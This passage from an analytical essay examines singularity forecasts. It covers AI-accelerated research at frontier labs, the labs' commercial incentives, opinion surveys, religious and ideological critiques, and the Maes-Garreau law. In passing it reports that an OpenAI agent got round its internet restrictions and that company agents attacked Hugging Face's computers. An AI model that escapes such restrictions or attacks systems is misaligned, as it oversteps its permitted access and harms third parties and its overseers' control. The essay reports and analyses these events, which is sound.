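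The evaluators have also had less access than Amodei promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not treating them like employees, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, so it is unclear how much he would still object if China agreed.

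### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Altman and Amodei share the premise that AI now helps to make better AI. In 2025 Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since people were using the tools and no system was rewriting itself unaided. The published figures for 2026 show a great deal of help:

- The typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.
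- In September Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
- OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security noted that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

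The companies reported all these numbers about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude was leading. The numbers also measure activity more than progress. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, but the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 56 per cent of the original time and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be unnecessary.

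Anthropic's own analysis found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which fits this arithmetic better than it fits the eightfold figure. The most recent estimate, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is that models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. This estimate is second-hand, from a Straits Times report about Amodei's proposal, but METR, unlike Anthropic, does not sell the models.

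Doubling the speed of research would be remarkable, but it would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Suppose people working alone need six months to develop each new model. If AI doubles their speed and its help stays at that level, a new model appears every three months. If each new model doubles the speed again, the intervals keep halving, as in the example of Kurzweil's scientists. The first model arrives on the same date in both cases, so researchers could not tell them apart from one measurement of the speed-up. They would have to see whether it grows from one model to the next.

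So there is good evidence that the feedback has begun, but very little that it is running away. Amodei's claim of drastically faster progress since the summer covers only a few months, which is too short to establish a trend. Still, people inside the companies are worried. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Fist and Khan are quite uncertain whether full automation is close. They want governments to take steps now that would make a slowdown possible and would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

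### Who profits from hope and alarm

Investors put more money into a company if they believe it is about to transform the world. The Faster, Please! article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", even though its writer is an enthusiast for economic growth. Ars Technica describes many of his statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches".

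Warnings can also promote AI companies, because a chief executive who says his industry's products might soon take over the internet is also saying how powerful they are. A large company can also afford audits that would ruin a small one. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly "a positioning statement". Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft for a share offering when he called for a slowdown in September. It went public on 19 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), eleven days before news of his second proposal. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. A phrase in his September essay supports this criticism. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which means the leading companies would keep their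 lead if everyone slowed down together.

The simplest version of this criticism doesn't fit the dates. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Both companies have also since accepted delays to their own models. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October.

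A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it is not conclusive, because a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests.

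Unlike critics who think the companies exaggerate, the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that Anthropic has understated both the danger and the difficulty of controlling it. A commercial motive is a good reason to check what Altman and Amodei say against outside measurements, but it doesn't prove that their hopes or warnings are mistaken.

### What the public and researchers expect

The American public is much more pessimistic about AI than AI experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years and 15 per cent a negative one. Among the public, 17 per cent expected a positive effect and 35 per cent a negative one.

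The experts know more about the technology, but most of them also chose to make a living from it, which people who dread AI are less likely to do. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with about 63 per cent of the men expecting a positive effect, compared with 36 per cent of the women.

Pew asked about AI in general, while Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences more directly about machines that surpass people. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers therefore see both possibilities, so Altman and Amodei are less unusual than they may seem in telling both stories. But the researchers answered in late 2023 and Pew's respondents in 2024, before AI did much AI research and before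 the attack on Hugging Face, so neither survey shows what people think now.

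## The charge that the singularity is a religion or an ideology

Some critics reject both the optimistic and the pessimistic accounts of the singularity. They argue that both retell religious stories about the end of the world and the salvation of the faithful, or express an ideology that suits the people who build the machines.

The most familiar version of this criticism is the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds". The phrase is usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod and appears in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals expect it, God takes true believers up to heaven before disaster strikes everyone else. The joke implies that programmers have invented a heaven for people like themselves. But in MacLeod's novel uploaded minds exist and have settled on Jupiter, so even there the singularity's resemblance to the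 Rapture does not make it imaginary.

Eden complained that such dismissals make the whole debate look illegitimate without answering anyone's argument. That is a fair criticism of the joke, but several critics have made the comparison carefully enough to deserve an answer.

### Geraci's comparison with apocalyptic writing

The fullest religious comparison is by Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. His main evidence, however, comes from four popular books, Moravec's *Mind Children* and *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. He compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. An article of the same year, *The Popular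 Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), sets out the parallels:

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good struggles against evil | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world | God will soon establish a perfect kingdom | Intelligent machines will soon create a virtual paradise and spread through the cosmos |
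| New bodies | The saved live for ever in glorified bodies | Uploaded people live for ever as software |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |
| Certainty | The change is part of God's plan | Evolution makes the change inevitable |

The match is close for these two authors, except in the first row, because slow neurons are not a moral evil. It is looser for others. Geraci notes, for example, that Warwick expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies. The parallel is weakest for displacement narratives. An ancient apocalypse was good news for the faithful because their oppressors would fall, and in Revelation a kingdom follows the catastrophe. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, everyone dies, although Yudkowsky still hopes for something like that kingdom if people first learn to build a safe machine.

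Geraci also thinks Western writers expect to upload their minds because their culture is steeped in Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world, even though most of these writers reject God. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan, where, in Shinto, both natural and manufactured things have spiritual power. Shinto priests held ceremonies when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Popular Japanese books portray robots as partners in the present world and do not promise an escape from it.

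One country is a small sample, as Geraci admits, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a median estimate of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. If apocalyptic Christianity were the main reason for expecting such machines soon, the North American group should have given the shorter estimate. But the survey did not cover uploading or immortality, where Geraci's explanation is more plausible.

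Geraci's claims about influence are better supported. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and the law it passed in 2003 mentions artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in California. Geraci also found that 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who answered his survey had read at least one of the books he studied, though he recruited them partly through a robotics website, where such readers are common.

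In 2010 Geraci argued that the forecasts deserved study "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect public expectations and government funding. He did not claim they were false. About eight years later, in *Engineering Prophecies*, he went further and wrote that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This is true but not very informative, since nobody would have survived to observe a vision that had come true. He also conceded that a chart of computing speed is more promising evidence than a prophet's dream.

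Kurzweil had already replied to the charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. He admitted apparent similarities with religion but said he had come to his view by tracking technology trends so that his inventions would reach the market at the right time, not by looking for an alternative to customary faith. That may well be how it started, but he has not kept the singularity and religion separate since. Fisher and Severini recall that he answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists.

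### From Teilhard to Huxley

Megan O'Gieblyn, an American essayist, explains more directly how religious ideas could have entered the subject. She studied at a Bible college, lost her faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She later realised that it offered much of what she had given up, including a future resurrection. In *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) she traces this resemblance back to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist.

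Teilhard thought evolution was leading towards ever greater consciousness. Human minds would become linked across the globe and finally converge at what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, adds that Teilhard advocated genetic engineering and imagined a vast communications network, both of which reappear in later writing on the singularity.

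Teilhard's friend Julian Huxley, an English biologist, links him to present-day transhumanists. In a 1951 lecture, Huxley proposed a similar philosophy without the theology and suggested calling it "transhumanism". Some of Teilhard's ideas therefore probably reached the movement, but this does not show that Kurzweil got his forecasts from them. Fisher and Severini, who cite O'Gieblyn's work, call the historical link between Teilhard and the singularity writers only "possible". Good's argument about machines that design better machines also does not depend on Teilhard, because it is based on what designing a machine involves and not on any direction in evolution.

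### Lanier and "cybernetic totalism"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", was less interested in where the beliefs came from than in what they did to the people who held them. In November 2000 Lanier, in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs that he called "cybernetic totalism". He listed six, of which the first five prepare the way for the last:

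1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience does not exist or does not matter.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster hardware will make computers better in kind and not only quicker.
6. Computers will therefore soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020, and human life afterwards will be either impossible or unrecognisable.

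Lanier rejected all six, but he thought readers could accept his objection to the last without accepting the others. He objected that "cyber-armageddonists have confused ideal computers with real computers". An ideal computer runs any program perfectly, but real software becomes more brittle as it grows, so faster chips mostly give people larger programs that fail in more complicated ways. Vinge's counterpoint to Moore's law is based on the same observation.

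This was a good criticism of programs that people write line by line. Like Dertouzos's remark about faster chips, it applies less well to neural networks, which did improve as the hardware improved. The fifth belief was therefore closer to the truth than Lanier thought, although the transformation he described had not happened by the end of 2020.

The list also makes the beliefs look more like a single creed than they are. Lanier noticed that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett seemed to hold the earlier ones without drawing the conclusion. An email by Jacques Du Pasquier, *Re* (Du Pasquier, 2002), quotes Dennett's reply telling Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism", and reports that the reply also dismissed the hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy. Someone can evidently think of the mind as a pattern of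 information and still reject the promise of immortality.

Lanier's political objection to cybernetic totalism is that it treats the future as inevitable. At the end of *One Half a Manifesto*, he compared it with Marxism, whose greatest crime, in his view, was claiming to be the only complete path to understanding life. He thought the two shared "a doctrine of historical predestination". People who believe that history has only one possible outcome have little reason to ask whether they want it, and they see anyone who objects as an obstacle. Lanier considered this creed especially powerful because its believers build the technology that everyone else uses.

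Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument*. He agreed with Lanier about the third belief, since he too thought that subjective experience mattered. He called evolution a movement in "a spiritual direction", towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, but denied that "any particular story is inevitable". He was sure only that evolution would keep accelerating. That answers part of the complaint, but Fisher and Severini quote him as calling the singularity our "destiny" in an interview published four months earlier, so Lanier had grounds for the charge of predestination.

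### Eugenics and the "TESCREAL bundle"

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. According to Globaia's summary of their argument, Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, soon after he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself".

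They published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises it. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism (an early, very optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks forward to spreading through space), the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, effective altruism (which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the label began as a convenience, because Bostrom alone has ties to several of these movements and listing them for every person in the paper had become unmanageable.

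Gebru and Torres argue from four premises. Modern transhumanism descends from eugenics but replaces state control over breeding with individual choice and new technology. Many of the people who made human-level AI a goal, or funded the work, belong to these movements. Discriminatory attitudes that drove the eugenicists, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, survive in these movements. Finally, an AI meant to do everything has no definite task, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they would test a bridge or a medical scanner. They conclude that pursuing such systems harms marginalised people and concentrates power, and that researchers should instead build systems with well-defined purposes.

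Transhumanists reply that eugenics was monstrous because it was coercive. Governments sterilised people against their will, whereas transhumanists want to let adults change their own bodies. This difference is important, but it does not fully answer the charge. If most parents chose children with higher test scores, people who could not afford the procedure, or did not want it, might be treated as inferior even if no law required it. Butler's joke about the extra limbs of the rich describes the same danger.

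James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when Gebru and Torres were already using the acronym in public. They said the bundle resembled a conspiracy theory and left out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. Bernal, a communist, is a good example of that tradition.

The members of the bundle also want very different things. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop the construction of superintelligence, while the investor Marc Andreessen, who for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, wants AI developed as fast as possible. Torres replies that the two sides' visions of the future are "more or less identical" and that they differ mainly over how to get there. That is partly right, since Yudkowsky does hope for a superhuman future. But Yudkowsky and Andreessen would give opposite answers about whether a data centre should open next year, and Yudkowsky's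 answer would be closer to that of Gebru and Torres.

Even if this intellectual history is entirely accurate, it cannot show that human-level AI is impossible or harmful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and researchers rightly still use both. The history is a reason to look for inherited prejudice, for example in how people define and rank intelligence, but it does not prove that the prejudice is there. The premise about testing is the strongest of the four, and it does not depend on the history. Yudkowsky and Soares have a related worry, that nobody can inspect a trained system and tell what goals it has.

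### Becker and technological salvation

Adam Becker, an American science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, combined the religious and political criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley has an "ideology of technological salvation" with three attractions. It reduces every problem, including politics and death, to one that technology can solve. It justifies endless growth, which profits those who already own the technology companies. It also offers transcendence, an escape from ordinary limits and morality, because almost anything seems permissible if the alternative is losing paradise or causing extinction.

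Becker goes beyond the purely religious comparison by arguing, on scientific grounds, that the promised futures will not happen. Mars, for instance, would make a very poor refuge because it has toxic soil, intense radiation and almost no air. He also points out that exponential trends always end. A simple calculation supports him. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and if that grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the entire output of the Sun in a little over a thousand years.

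Growth must therefore stop, but not necessarily before 2045. A thousand years is ample time for a singularity, and Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a limit. Becker needs evidence of limits that apply within decades. He has some for computer chips, whose parts are approaching the size of a few atoms, but that limit would end only one of Kurzweil's paradigms.

The claim about profit fits Kurzweil's optimism better than Yudkowsky's warnings, since Yudkowsky wants investors to stop building their most valuable product. Becker can answer that talk of all-powerful machines still draws attention away from present harms and makes the companies seem more important. Altman and Amodei have faced the same suspicion. Becker's point about priorities is more useful. If a billionaire can justify any present sacrifice by the trillions of people who might live in space, it matters a great deal how likely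 those people are to exist, and the billionaire should not be the only judge of that.

### Do forecasters pick dates that suit them?

Several of these critics suspect wishful thinking, and one form of that suspicion can be tested statistically. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who had publicly predicted uploading. She compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70 and found that the two tended to coincide. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar, and in 2007 Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before the end of their own expected lives, so that they will be among the first to benefit.

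Some famous forecasts seem to fit this pattern. Good turned 84 in 2000, the last year of his forecast for an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge would have been 86 in 2030, the end of his forecast window, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, his forecast date. Most people born in 1948 will not live that long, but he expects medicine to keep him alive. Yudkowsky does not fit, since he hoped for a superhuman mind before he was 32.

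A few well-known names are easy to cherry-pick, and Maes's result may have been a coincidence. If her colleagues were mostly about 50 and expected uploading in about twenty years, their predictions would fall around their seventieth birthdays even if none had thought about death.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, tested the law on a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year and compared it with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy. The predicted dates did not cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, where the law would place them. AI Impacts later examined the same collection and found almost no relation between a forecaster's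 age and the number of years he or she expected to wait, whereas the law implies that older forecasters expect a shorter wait.

The test did show that more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after they made their prediction. The share was about the same among experts, non-experts, and people whose predicted dates had already passed. Twenty years may be convenient because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember the forecast.

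Armstrong and Sotala were not neutral, because the institute that collected the predictions was devoted to the subject. But the finding that experts did no better than amateurs was unflattering to the institute. A more serious limitation is that the predictions are about human-level AI, not immortality. People can want a thinking machine without caring whether they live to see it, so the law might still hold for predictions about uploading or life extension.

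Kurzweil's forecasts give the charge some support. His date for longevity escape velocity has slipped from about 2011, when he turned 63, to the early 2030s, when he will be in his early eighties. His own survival depends on that date, and it has stayed within his likely lifetime. His date for the singularity, by contrast, has not changed since 2005. Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary optimism about medical research.

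Wishful thinking is a poor explanation of the displacement narrative, because Yudkowsky and Joy did not want their predictions to come true. Fear can also distort a forecast, and some people may enjoy being the first to see a danger, but a critic who can cite either hope or fear as the motive can explain any prediction.

### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, trace the disagreement to people's views of history rather than to their wishes. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak forms. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists because they consider the change practically certain, while Bostrom is a weak one because he calls it likely. Modis is a weak skeptic because he makes long-range forecasts too, but with a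 different curve. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic because she doubts that anyone should make such forecasts.

They argue that three questions divide the camps and that science cannot settle any of them. Is intelligence possible without biology, and could people recognise it? How far back should a forecaster look for trends? Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stall?

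To clarify the last, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of the bottlenecks that hold innovation back. If bottlenecks grow faster, the result is stagnation, and if innovations do, they call it a singularity. That definition is too broad, because it includes ordinary exponential growth, which is nothing like Good's explosion. For example, if better tools raise researchers' output by 7 per cent a year while harder problems lower it by about 5 per cent, progress doubles about every 37 years.

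Fisher and Severini also suspect that belief in the singularity influences evidence that appears neutral. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the researchers behind the survey. Such people are unusually likely to take the idea seriously.

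The criticism of that survey is sound, but the result has held up with a better sample. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Fisher and Severini could reply that the same assumptions had spread through the whole profession by then. That may be so, but researchers had also seen a decade of rapid progress, which is a good reason to change their minds.

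Fisher and Severini overstate their case when they say that the debate does not depend on technical questions with scientific answers. Whether a machine truly understands anything may remain a philosophical question, but people can observe whether it does a scientist's job. Researchers can also partly measure whether innovations are outpacing bottlenecks, and the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research are early attempts to do so. Fisher and Severini themselves cite evidence of falling research productivity, which would be irrelevant if facts could not inform the debate.

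The critics' best point is that belief in the singularity may be self-fulfilling. Companies and governments that consider superintelligence inevitable have a strong motive to build it first, and if enough of them act on that motive, they may bring it about, whether they hope for it or dread it. This is a better reason to challenge claims of inevitability than any resemblance to Revelation, and it supports Lanier's complaint about predestination.

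### What a resemblance to religion can show

Geraci and O'Gieblyn help to explain why stories about the singularity persuade people. A reader who grew up with heaven and judgement already knows this kind of story, and one who has lost a religion may miss what it offered. This appeal has probably helped books about the singularity sell better than they would have on technical arguments alone. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a dream in which technology will repair a broken world and free people from bodies that are bound to die.

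A forecast's resemblance to religion counts against it only if false forecasts have that resemblance more often than true ones. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being true, then notices that it sounds like an apocalypse. If 60 per cent of false forecasts of great change sound like that, but only 40 per cent of true ones do, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. If the two figures are equal, the chance stays at 20 per cent. They may well be nearly equal, because someone who correctly foresaw an enormous change would also talk about the end of one world and the beginning of another.

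Some early predictions about nuclear energy resembled religious prophecy and still proved partly right. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote that people who could release the energy of atoms might turn the world into "one smiling Garden of Eden". H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's book for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world state. This story of destruction followed by paradise is as close to Revelation as anything in Kurzweil. Neither the paradise nor the world state came about, but a critic who had dismissed the whole story as religion would have been wrong about the bombs, which were the most important part.

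The comparison is more useful for identifying which premises to check. In a salvation story the faithful must survive, so the doubtful premises in transition narratives are likely to be that medicine will improve in time, that an upload is the same person, and that enhanced minds will be kind to everyone else. Kurzweil gives much less evidence for these than for the growth of computing. In displacement narratives, the premise to check is the machine's power. Unlike a god, a machine that has to obtain hardware, run experiments and avoid discovery can fail, so anyone who predicts extinction needs to show that the machine would probably succeed.
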